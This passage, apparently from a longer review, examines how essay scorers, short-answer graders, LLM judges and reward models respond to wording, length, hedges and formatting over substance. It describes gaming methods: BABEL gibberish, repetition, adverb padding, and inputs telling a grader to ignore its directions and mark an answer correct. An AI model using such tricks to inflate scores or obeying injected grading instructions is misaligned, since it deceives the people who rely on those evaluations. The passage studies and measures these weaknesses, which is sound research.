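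Like the philosophers, these forecasters had little reason to write for the scorer, because the tournament judged them on their probabilities and GPT-4o did not yet exist. The scoring scale also resembles a presence-based criterion, because it measures how clearly a pattern appears in the text. GPT-4o had to interpret a description of each pattern instead of matching keywords, so it might reject an empty phrase that AutoIC would count, but it is unclear how reliably it would do so. When the researchers had it score the same explanations one pattern at a time instead of all 60 together, only about 60% of its scores stayed the same.

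## Essay-scoring software and nonsense essays

Essay-scoring engines measure many more features of a text than AutoIC does. One of the best documented is e-rater, which Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. ETS runs it alongside human raters on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admissions test. Critics have gotten top scores from e-rater for essays that make no sense.

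### How an engine turns features into a score

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s, saw that a computer could not directly measure qualities such as apt word choice. It could measure a stand-in, such as the proportion of words not on a list of common ones. Les Perelman, a retired writing teacher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is among the best-known critics of essay-scoring software. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), he calls these stand-ins proxies and compares them to a home library. Walls full of books suggest that the owner is well read, but anyone can buy books by the foot.

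An early version of e-rater used hedges and other markers as some of its proxies. *Enriching Automated Essay Scoring Using Discourse Marking*, by Burstein, Kukich and colleagues, describes a prototype that extracted 57 features from each essay. It tagged "may" as a sign of speculation and "perhaps" as an expression of belief, and used other cue words to work out where each argument began and how the writer developed it.

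For each essay question, the developers gave the program 270 essays that people had already scored. They then used regression to select and weight the features that best predicted those scores. The number of verbs such as "could", "might" and "may" helped predict the score on 12 of the 15 questions, although the paper does not report whether more of them went with higher or lower scores. On new essays, the program came within one point of a human rater 87% to 94% of the time, about as often as two human raters came within one point of each other. That standard is lenient on a six-point scale, since a program that gave every essay a 4 would come within one point of every human score of 3, 4 or 5.

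Later versions of e-rater use about a dozen broader features, and the same set can score essays on many different questions. The main ones are:

| Quality | What e-rater measures |
|---|---|
| Organisation and development | The number of sections in the essay and their average length |
| Vocabulary | How rare and how long the words are |
| Correctness | Errors in grammar, usage and mechanics that the software can detect |
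| Sentence variety | The range of sentence structures |
| Coherence (2016 version) | Transition words and chains of related words |

An invented engine with only three features shows what can go wrong:

score = 1 + 0.005 × words + (average letters per word − 4) − 0.2 × errors per 100 words

The formula does not measure whether sentences mean anything, so nonsense can outscore an honest essay. An honest 400-word essay averaging 4.5 letters per word, with two errors per 100 words, scores 1 + 2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 3.1. A 600-word essay of error-free nonsense averaging 5.5 letters per word scores 1 + 3 + 1.5 − 0 = 5.5.

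ETS's researchers have been open about this emphasis on form. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) tested whether e-rater would predict human scores better if it also compared an essay's vocabulary with that of good and bad essays on the same question. The comparison hardly helped. On GRE essays that argue for a position, the correlation with a human rater rose from 0.79 to 0.80, while two human raters correlated at 0.74. The researchers concluded that the raters had not given much weight to content either.

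Form and content probably go together in most essays written in good faith, as with AutoIC's phrases, so these correlations could also appear if the raters cared only about content. In that case, we could learn little from them about a writer who produced the form alone.

### Experts who tried to fool e-rater

Before ETS began using e-rater on the GRE, it tested whether writers could trick the program. In *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited students, linguistics professors, test specialists and others to write GRE essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. They told the writers how e-rater worked and which cue words it looked for. Two trained readers then scored the essays without knowing each writer's aim.

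The 27 participants wrote 63 essays. They expected 30 to get a higher score from e-rater than from the readers, and they were right about 26. The gap was at least two points for eight of the 26, but only half a point for six others. A half-point gap means little, because the readers gave different scores to almost half of the essays. Getting an undeservedly low score was harder, and the writers managed it in 10 of 24 attempts.

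Repetition was the most effective way to inflate an e-rater score. Some writers copied the same set of paragraphs several times, and others repeated one paragraph with a few words changed. E-rater also overrated essays that rambled or used faulty logic, as long as they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), some essays that received a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from human readers used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with the claim they were supposed to analyse.

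The writers' tricks also included stock phrases. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite the experiment as evidence that phrases such as "from one perspective" and "on the other hand" can have an outsized effect on scores. The experiment does not show how many points the phrases alone added, because the writers did not submit the same essay with and without them. NCTE notes that some of the essays e-rater underrated made subtle transitions between ideas. A reader can follow such transitions without a "however", but a program looking for cue words may miss them.

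ETS responded by having later versions flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them directly to human raters. Perelman kept finding other weaknesses. In one essay he blamed high tuition fees on greedy teaching assistants with private jets and starring roles in films, and e-rater gave it the highest possible score. Time magazine reported the result and added that the program favoured words such as "however" and "moreover".

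### The BABEL generator

Defenders of the scoring software replied to Perelman that expert writers could fool it but students could not. To answer them, he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built an essay-writing program in 2014 that had less intelligence than any student. They met once a week for four weeks to build it, and called it the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator.

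A user types in one to three keywords, and BABEL generates about 500 words of gibberish around them. The sentences are mostly grammatical and full of long, rare words. One GRE essay contains the words "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration". BABEL also copies the form of an argument. In another essay, a sentence begins with "Despite the fact that", a phrase that usually introduces a concession, and ends with "student is both inquisitive and tranquil".

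The team tried BABEL on the four engines they could access: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric called My Access, and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. Perelman reports high scores from all four. Pearson, another testing company, refused to let him try its Intelligent Essay Assessor.

Perelman's detailed figures are for e-rater, which he accessed by paying for practice GRE tests online. A table on his web page *BABEL Generator* lists 38 scored essays, half arguing for a position and half evaluating someone else's argument. Sixteen received the top score of 6, 18 received a 5 and four received a 4, for an average of 5.3. Feedback on high-scoring essays included the comment that the writer "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

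Length seems to have affected scores a great deal. The four essays that received a 4 were the only ones with fewer than 540 words, while every essay with a 6 had at least 896. Perelman made the longer essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random. One of these had 1,071 words and received a 0 with a warning about its length. But the longer essays also contained more paragraphs, rare words and transitions, and nobody varied these features separately, so the results don't show which raised the scores.

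The BABEL scores also come from practice tests that no person marked. In the real GRE, a human rater reads every essay. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) describes a procedure in which a second person reads the essay if e-rater's score differs from the first rater's by more than half a point, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. A BABEL essay would therefore gain nothing from e-rater's 6. By 2020, according to Perelman, ETS was averaging the human score with e-rater's when the two closely agreed. That would still stop gibberish from benefiting, but a student who gained a few tenths of a point from padding could keep part of the gain.

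### ETS's detector

ETS's researchers responded with *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), which first confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. They had BABEL write more than 100,000 essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks, and e-rater's 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or 5 without flagging any. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, gave lower scores on three of the tasks. Scores changed little on a fourth task and not at all on the fifth, which asked test-takers to summarise and compare two sources. The researchers acknowledge that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

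They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to recognise BABEL essays. It used the features that e-rater already calculated and learned from BABEL essays and real student essays with similar e-rater scores. It made no mistakes on the 41,260 essays held back for testing.

False alarms were rare as well. The researchers ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (The figure of 76 in the paper's abstract covers only the summary task.) Human raters had given 58 of the 90 a score of 0 or no score, 31 a score of 1, and one a score of 2. A flag only sends the essay to another person, so a student flagged by accident would lose very little. ETS received a patent on the method in December 2023.

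The classifier succeeded largely because BABEL's vocabulary is so strange. For each feature, Cahill and colleagues calculated a statistic that is 0 if BABEL's essays and students' essays have the same spread of values and 1 if their values don't overlap at all. It was 1.00 for vocabulary sophistication on all five tasks, but only 0.22 for coherence on a task that asked applicants to graduate school to evaluate an argument. E-rater's measure of coherence therefore barely distinguished gibberish from students' essays on the task where reasoning matters most.

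Perelman called the detector a solution in search of a problem. No student can run BABEL in an exam room, and he built it to expose the engine's weaknesses, not to help anyone cheat. He argued that the detector would almost certainly miss a student who used BABEL's methods by padding an essay or memorising long words and redundant pairs such as "undoubtedly and indubitably".

He is right about what the detector misses. A student who writes ordinary sentences, stretches them to 900 words and begins each paragraph with "however" will not use BABEL's vocabulary, so the classifier will have little evidence for flagging the essay. Cahill and colleagues accept much of this. They describe BABEL as an extreme case and say that essays mixing nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch. The detector also does not change how e-rater scores the essays it lets through.

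It is less clear how much such a student would gain. BABEL essays have rare words in nearly every sentence and no spelling mistakes, and they are often close to the maximum length. Few students could manage all of this under time pressure. In an earlier ETS study, which Cahill and colleagues summarise, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. That's fair, although a student working from memory might not fit in many more.

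Evidence from real exams is suggestive at best. Perelman cites a 1983 report in which human readers noticed that students in a batch of Brooklyn College placement essays had used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. He also points to GRE essays from mainland China, which e-rater scored as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that students might be reproducing passages they had memorised at coaching schools, which human raters would mark down as somewhat off topic. Perelman also offers another explanation, that e-rater misses many mistakes with "a" and "the", and it isn't possible to tell from the score gap alone which explanation is right.

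Cahill and colleagues gave a better answer to his criticism in the second half of ETS's paper, where they tried to measure whether an essay's words belong together. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts, and averaged the similarity of every pair of content words in the essay. This measure doesn't require examples of BABEL essays. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive student essays, but on the summary task the two groups overlapped considerably.

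Even this measure would not detect an empty argument, because it ignores the order of the words. Shuffling every word in a good essay would not change the average. An essay that repeats one point about washing machines in slightly different words should also score well, since all its words are related.

### Padding short answers

Shuffled words can fool software that marks short factual answers, even though these programs are supposed to check content and so ought to be less sensitive to style. In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan, Cahill and colleagues (2020) generated bad answers by several methods and submitted them to scoring systems. Up to 60% of the answers they made by shuffling the words of real answers fooled a system.

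Students could plausibly add a few adjectives and adverbs to an answer, though they are unlikely to hand in shuffled words. In one experiment, researchers inserted such adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers to see whether grading programs would accept them as correct. The programs used BERT and T5, two language models from before the chatbot era, which learn to grade from examples. If correct answers in those examples happen to contain more of certain adverbs, a model can learn to treat the adverbs as evidence of correctness. The researchers looked for words with this effect by submitting answers and checking how the programs graded them, as a student could with a practice system. Adding the words lowered the programs' accuracy by 10 to 22 percentage points.

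Human graders found the padded answers less natural but were not significantly more suspicious of cheating. Such padding is a more realistic threat than BABEL because a student can memorise a few adverbs, and a detector can hardly flag everyone who uses them.

In a 2014 study that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers attacked three open-source short-answer graders by making answers longer, repeating words from the question or adding general academic words. Some of these tricks had a large effect, but the effect varied greatly between graders, and the researchers warned that nobody could predict it from a grader's design. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues found three main types of gaming that worked on graders used in medical education. Training the graders on examples of these tricks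 significantly reduced the tricks' success.

### Essay graders built on newer language models

Newer language models are much better at recognising answers with no content. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) gave a rubric-based grading model inputs such as "I don't know", instructions to ignore its directions and mark the answer correct, and text that imitated the format of a score. The model rejected more than 90% of them. Some of its mistakes were ones e-rater could not make. When the whole answer was the word "solution", the model sometimes credited the student with a correct justification taken from the reference answer. It also occasionally gave partial credit to an answer containing praise of its own quality. These were crude attacks, though, and a grader that catches them might still overrate a fluent, on-topic essay with no argument.

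Walsh and Ivan came closer to testing this. Their system scores short answers about workplace and student dilemmas from 1 to 5. Like e-rater, it combines features with weights fitted to human scores, but models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series identify the features, such as whether the student suggests a way to resolve a conflict. The researchers altered 545 answers in various ways and scored them again:

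| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill under test | 3.09 |
| Summary of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 3.28 |

Repetition, which had worked well on e-rater, now lowered the score. But Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi of another recent system, in which repeating the answer raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. That system used a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, so using a transformer doesn't by itself prevent the problem.

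The stock sentence was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." It raised the average score by 0.17 points, or 0.16 standard deviations on the researchers' measure. This is a small effect, but a student can memorise the twelve words and attach them to any answer. The standard deviation of the scores also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which is consistent with weak answers gaining the most. Walsh and Ivan point out that the sentence is partly relevant, because the test measures respectfulness among other things, but it doesn't describe how the student would handle the particular dilemma. They tested only this phrase.

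More sophisticated wording raised scores modestly. The researchers had a language model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex English while keeping the meaning. The simplest versions, at about the reading level of an eight-year-old, averaged 2.89, and the most complex, at the level of a first-year university student, averaged 3.22. Part of that gap may reflect lost detail, because the simplest versions were also the shortest. In one example, the model made many changes, including replacing a statement that two students' concerns "are both valid" with "Both are right", and the answer kept its score of 4.6.

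Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. They designed the system to ignore writing quality, so an engine meant to assess prose might respond more strongly to polish. Their last experiment suggests that the system still has trouble judging relevance. When they paired answers with the wrong question, the average score fell to 1.69 if the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 if it tested the same one. Just 13% of the answers in the second group received the minimum score. An answer that showed the right general skill could keep a good part of its marks without addressing the question.

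## How to test whether wording alone changes a grade

Walsh and Ivan could measure the effect of their stock sentence because they scored the same answers with and without it. Much of the evidence about markers is weaker. Researchers look at texts that were already graded and find that those with more hedges have higher grades, but this doesn't show whether the hedges raised the grades.

### Why a correlation proves little

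People who reason well may also hedge more, so hedges and high grades can go together even when the grader ignores hedges completely. In the earlier example of 100 essays, a phrase appeared in 21 of the 30 deep essays and 14 of the 70 shallow ones. Suppose a grader gives every deep essay 5.0 and every shallow essay 2.5, whatever phrases they contain:

average with the phrase = (21 × 5.0 + 14 × 2.5) / 35 = 4.0

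average without the phrase = (9 × 5.0 + 56 × 2.5) / 65 ≈ 2.8

The essays with the phrase score more than a point higher, yet deleting it from all of them would not change any grade. A phrase could also raise the grade of every essay that contains it and still show no correlation with grades, if weak writers use it most.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in reward models. If the gloomy texts in a collection also have more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will seem to penalize gloom. Researchers can adjust for typos, as Uccelli and colleagues did for length and vocabulary, but they can adjust only for features they have thought to measure. They need to know how much the score would change if only the feature being tested changed.

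### Minimal pairs and the four-cell design

A minimal pair is two texts with the same substance that differ only in the feature under test. If a grader consistently gives them different grades, the wording must be responsible. Many graders, human and machine, grade the same text slightly differently from one reading to the next, so a test needs many pairs.

Even a reliable difference is hard to interpret by itself. Half a point matters little if the grader puts four points between good and bad reasoning, and a great deal if the grader puts only one. It may also matter whether weak or strong arguments gain more. A four-cell design covers both questions by taking a weak and a strong argument and writing each with and without markers. These are constructed average scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

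| | Plain | With markers | Marker effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak substance | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Strong substance | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Substance effect | 2.5 | 1.7 | |

Three numbers sum up the grader's behaviour:

- Mean marker effect: (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8. This is the average gain from adding the phrases, if weak and strong arguments are equally common.
- Mean substance effect: (2.5 + 1.7) / 2 = 2.1. The grader does respond to reasoning, and more than twice as strongly as to markers.
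- Interaction: 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. Markers add 0.8 points less to a strong argument than to a weak one. (It is a coincidence that this matches the size of the mean marker effect.)

The most worrying result for a teacher is that markers raise the weak argument's score three times as much as the strong one's, shrinking the gap between them from 2.5 points to 1.7. With a pass mark of 3.5, the weak argument passes only with markers.

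A positive interaction would be more reassuring. If markers added nothing to weak arguments and 0.4 points to strong ones, the grader might be giving credit for the phrases only when there was reasoning behind them. A negative interaction may simply reflect the top of the scale, because a text that already scores 6.8 out of 7 has almost no room to gain. The strong argument in the table could still gain two points, so this explanation is less likely there, though some graders hardly ever give a 7.

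*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that happens to fill three of the four cells. It concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the end of the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

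Adding a phrase about paradox raised a false sentence's score by 0.19 points, while getting the physics right added 0.01. This is one example from one model, and it doesn't include a correct sentence with the phrase, so we can't calculate the interaction between the phrase and correctness. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher score to the sentence's greater length, but we can't separate the effect of length from that of mentioning paradox in this example.

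### Controls

Several controls can rule out explanations of this kind:

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Add neutral filler of the same length to another copy | Crediting markers with an effect of length |
| Remove markers from some texts as well as adding them to others | Crediting markers with an effect of the editing |
| Check that each edit preserved the meaning | Comparing texts that make different claims |
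| Try several wordings of each marker | Drawing general conclusions from one unusual phrase |
| Get grades from experts who don't know which texts were edited | Calling a higher grade inflated when the text has improved |

For the sentence about the cat, suitable filler might be "in a thought experiment about quantum mechanics", which has the same number of words and mentions no paradox. If this filler also raised the score to 4.66, length would be the better explanation.

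Researchers can't replace the filler with a standard deduction for length, because judges respond to length differently. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A test without filler would therefore tend to overstate the value of markers with Llama as the judge and understate it with Claude.

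Removing markers as well as adding them helps separate the effect of the marker from the effect of editing. Suppose a marker raises a text's score by 0.8 points, but any edit makes the text slightly clumsier and lowers its score by 0.3. Adding the marker to plain texts will then raise their scores by only 0.5 points, while removing it from marked texts will lower theirs by 1.1. The average of the two changes is 0.8, the marker's true effect. A gap between them can also mean that the marker has a larger effect on the texts that had it originally, so both figures are worth reporting.

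One of Reber and colleagues' samples shows why someone has to check that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. A chatbot had apologised for not understanding what a user meant by "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. When the researchers told another model to make this reply more positive and change nothing else, it instead explained that Task Rabbit is a service that finds people to help with odd jobs. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. Anyone who assumed the two replies differed only in tone would attribute the increase to tone, when it may have come from answering the question.

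Expert grades are needed because some wording changes do improve a text. Soumik also tested formatting, using pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, choosing it 73% to 97% of the time. To check whether it really was easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs, and on average they chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. Readability therefore seems to explain only a small part of the judges' preference, although two people and 30 pairs give only a rough standard.

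Stylistic markers may also sway experts who grade reasoning depth, just as vocabulary swayed the students who found random sentences profound. It would help to have several experts grade independently, show each expert only one version of a text, and ask them to identify the evidence and inferences behind their grade.

### When a hedge changes the claim

Adding a hedge changes what a claim means, so the hedged and plain versions can't be a perfect minimal pair. The word "may" weakens a claim, which is right when the mechanic is only guessing, as with the worn bearings. But "repairing the machine may save £330" casts doubt on the result of a subtraction for no reason. A grader who scores the two versions differently could therefore be right to do so.

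Researchers can deal with this by adding the same hedge to both certain and uncertain claims, then comparing the effects. A grader who follows the evidence should reward "may" in the sentence about the bearings and mark it down, or at least give no credit for it, in the sentence about the subtraction. If both sentences gain equally, the grader is responding to the word rather than to whether it fits the evidence.

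Bare perspective phrases such as "others would argue for a new machine" cause less trouble, because they leave the original recommendation at full strength.

### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to write them. But a model told to change one feature tends to change others. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even though they had asked it to change nothing else. A grader may then prefer the rewritten text because of its spelling.

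Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. They compare the first rewrite with a second one that reverses the change, and leave the original out of the comparison. Both texts have then been through the model, so both should have clean spelling. Write R(y) for the score of text y, Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for a rewrite that lacks it. For an original text that has the feature, the estimated effect is

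R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for an original text that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Averaging these differences over all the texts gives the estimated effect of the feature.

To check the method, the researchers needed a feature whose true effect they could be fairly sure of. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began "Great to see", had no typos and scored −5.6. The second began "It was great to see" and also scored −5.6.

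Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, as expected. Across the whole collection, as the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it. Editing in both directions would not have fixed this, because only the reviews that started with a vowel had typos to correct.

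The correction also changed the results for real reward models. The estimated effect of length on scores was much larger with simple averages than with double rewrites, and Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the simpler method. Reports that graders reward hedging could be exaggerated in the same way if they rely on simple averages.

The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the model's unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. But a model usually lengthens a text when asked to add hedges and shortens it when asked to remove them. This difference in length doesn't cancel out, so the test still needs neutral filler. Double rewriting also doesn't correct for a hedge that weakens a claim.

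Some texts also have no sensible place for the feature. Reber and colleagues had a model reverse the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, then reverse it again. The result described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Adding hedges to an essay in which every claim is certain could produce equally odd wording.

### Benchmarks that set polish against correctness

Before the EMBER benchmark tested hedges directly, researchers built tests in which the worse answer looks better. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other does not. Experts agreed on the right choice 94% of the time.

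For 319 of the pairs, Zeng and colleagues looked for a wrong answer with more surface appeal than the right one. One method paired a weak model's answer to the instruction with a stronger model's answer to a similar but different instruction. On these 319 pairs, judges based on GPT-4 chose correctly 73% of the time with a simple prompt and up to 83% with better ones. Judges based on ChatGPT and two other models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. ChatGPT's low score is partly due to selection, because the researchers had discarded pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right.

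Small judges still do poorly on these pairs. *VERA* (2026) presents a method for training such judges and reports scores of 65% for one with 8 billion parameters and 70% for one with 14 billion. Both scores were higher than those from the best alternative training method.

RM-Bench, the source of the sentences about the cat, is closer to a four-cell design. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. A reward model compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. A comparison is "Easy" when the right answer is more elaborate in style, "Normal" when the styles match, and "Hard" when the wrong answer is more elaborate. The model with the best average in 2024 scored 89.0% on Easy but 46.6% on Hard, so elaborate style often outweighed correctness.

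The best reward models have since almost closed that gap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 97.6% on Easy and 93.5% on Hard for its strongest model, which was trained on a very large set of carefully filtered preferences. General-purpose language models have also improved as judges. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B averages 89.8% across the three levels, compared with 73.1% for GPT-4o. A larger Qwen3.5 model averages only 82.2%, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

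But many reward models still have the old weakness. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five that scored between 45% and 60% on Hard. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model newly trained on an older public dataset that scored 42.4%.

The researchers who built that model also showed why a high score on Hard is not enough. In one experiment, they weighted each training example only by the lengths of its two answers, to discourage a preference for long ones. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, but accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 46.3%. The model had largely swapped a preference for elaborate answers for a preference for plain ones, so it would have seemed to improve if the test had only paired polished wrong answers with plain right ones.

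Both benchmarks also count only which answer wins. The grader in the constructed example gives the weak argument with markers 3.7 and the strong plain one 5.0, so it would pass such a test even though 1.2 of the weak argument's points come from its phrases. A judge can therefore do well on RM-Bench and still be sensitive to wording. One version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.5% on Hard, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which compared judges' choices before and after changes to the answers, found that version highly susceptible to several biases.

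## What hedges and stock phrases do to grades given by language models

A judge that reacts to wording may lower a grade as easily as raise it. In the most direct tests on language models, adding a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" to the start of an answer usually lowered its score.

### Hedged answers to factual questions

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark of answers that people have marked right or wrong. For each answer, the researchers had GPT-4o write one version with a phrase expressing certainty, such as "very confidently", and another with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure". They used the 20 phrases of each kind that language models of the time produced most often. Human annotators then checked the versions and corrected unnatural wording.

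The larger part of EMBER consists of 2,000 answers to factual questions by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A judge receives the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and decides whether the chatbot was correct. Five judges accepted these shares of GPT-4's 844 correct answers:

| Judge | Plain | With a certainty phrase | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
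| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The hedges affected the larger Llama model far less than the smaller one, but GPT-4o lost 19 points, more than the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

The researchers also calculated a verdict switch rate, the percentage of answers on which the judge changed its verdict after they added a phrase. The rate combines right verdicts that became wrong and wrong verdicts that became right. For Llama-3-8B and the hedged answers in the table, it was 47.3 + 0.1 = 47.4%, so nearly every switch went against a correct answer. For GPT-4-turbo, it was 0.6 + 2.6 = 3.2%, and most of the switches favoured the hedged answer.

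Hedges also made judges reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B accepted 53.2% of GPT-4's wrong answers in their plain form and 12.8% with a hedge. But it had become stricter with right and wrong answers alike, and was no better at telling them apart. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers it accepted shrank from 41.8 points to 35.0. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap shrank from 74.8 points to 62.3.

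In the other part of EMBER, the judge sees 823 instructions, each with two answers, and has to pick the correct one. Llama-3-8B did so 77.0% of the time when both answers were plain, 94.1% when only the wrong answer had a hedge, and 46.8% when only the correct answer had one. For GPT-4o the figures were 93.3%, 96.2% and 88.3%. GPT-4-turbo had slightly favoured hedges in the table above, but here its accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 86.3% when the correct answer had a hedge.

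Certainty phrases also lower grades, but by less than hedges do. When only the correct answer contained one, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 67.4%. Some of the loss may come from clumsy writing. One of the benchmark's sample answers reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which few people would write. Clumsiness alone doesn't explain why hedges lower grades more than certainty phrases, unless the hedges also read worse.

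Human annotators' accuracy barely changed with the phrasing. Nine annotators judged answers to 100 of the factual questions. Three saw plain answers, three saw answers with certainty phrases, and three saw hedged answers. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively. The sample is small, but a drop like GPT-4o's would have been obvious.

In a last experiment, Llama-3-70B compared answers by GPT-4o with answers by the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. This effect is much bigger than the one for the same judge in the table. In this experiment both answers could be correct, or neither, so the judge often had little besides wording to separate them. Preferring the plainer of two correct answers is also reasonable when there is nothing to be unsure about. Marking a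 correct answer as incorrect because it contains "I'm not sure" is harder to defend, since the judge had the reference answer.

### Hedged research papers and newer judges

EMBER's five judges are now old models, and short factual answers leave little room for reasoning. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on reviewing scientific papers, which is closer to grading depth. They used 504 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference that had accepted half of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each paper, with instructions to leave the evidence and the scope of every claim unchanged. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6.

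Six language models then reviewed one version at a time and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10. In the remaining cases, the two versions tied:

| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Average rating, confident | Average rating, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
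| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 | 5.3 |

All six models rated the confident versions higher on average. The differences are modest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings varied by about half a point when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. But a small, consistent difference matters near an acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version.

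The hedges seem to have affected ratings more than the confident phrases did. All six reviewers rated the hedged versions below the originals, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. The researchers also edited individual phrases and submitted the edited versions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude.

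The conference's decisions are a rough guide to which papers had strong substance, so the results can be read somewhat like those of the four-cell design. Reviewers rated hedged versions lower among both accepted and rejected papers, although Gemini's difference on rejected papers was too small to distinguish from chance. Reviewers also made more positive comments about the confident versions' presentation, and about their methods, theory and contribution, which were supposed to be the same in both versions.

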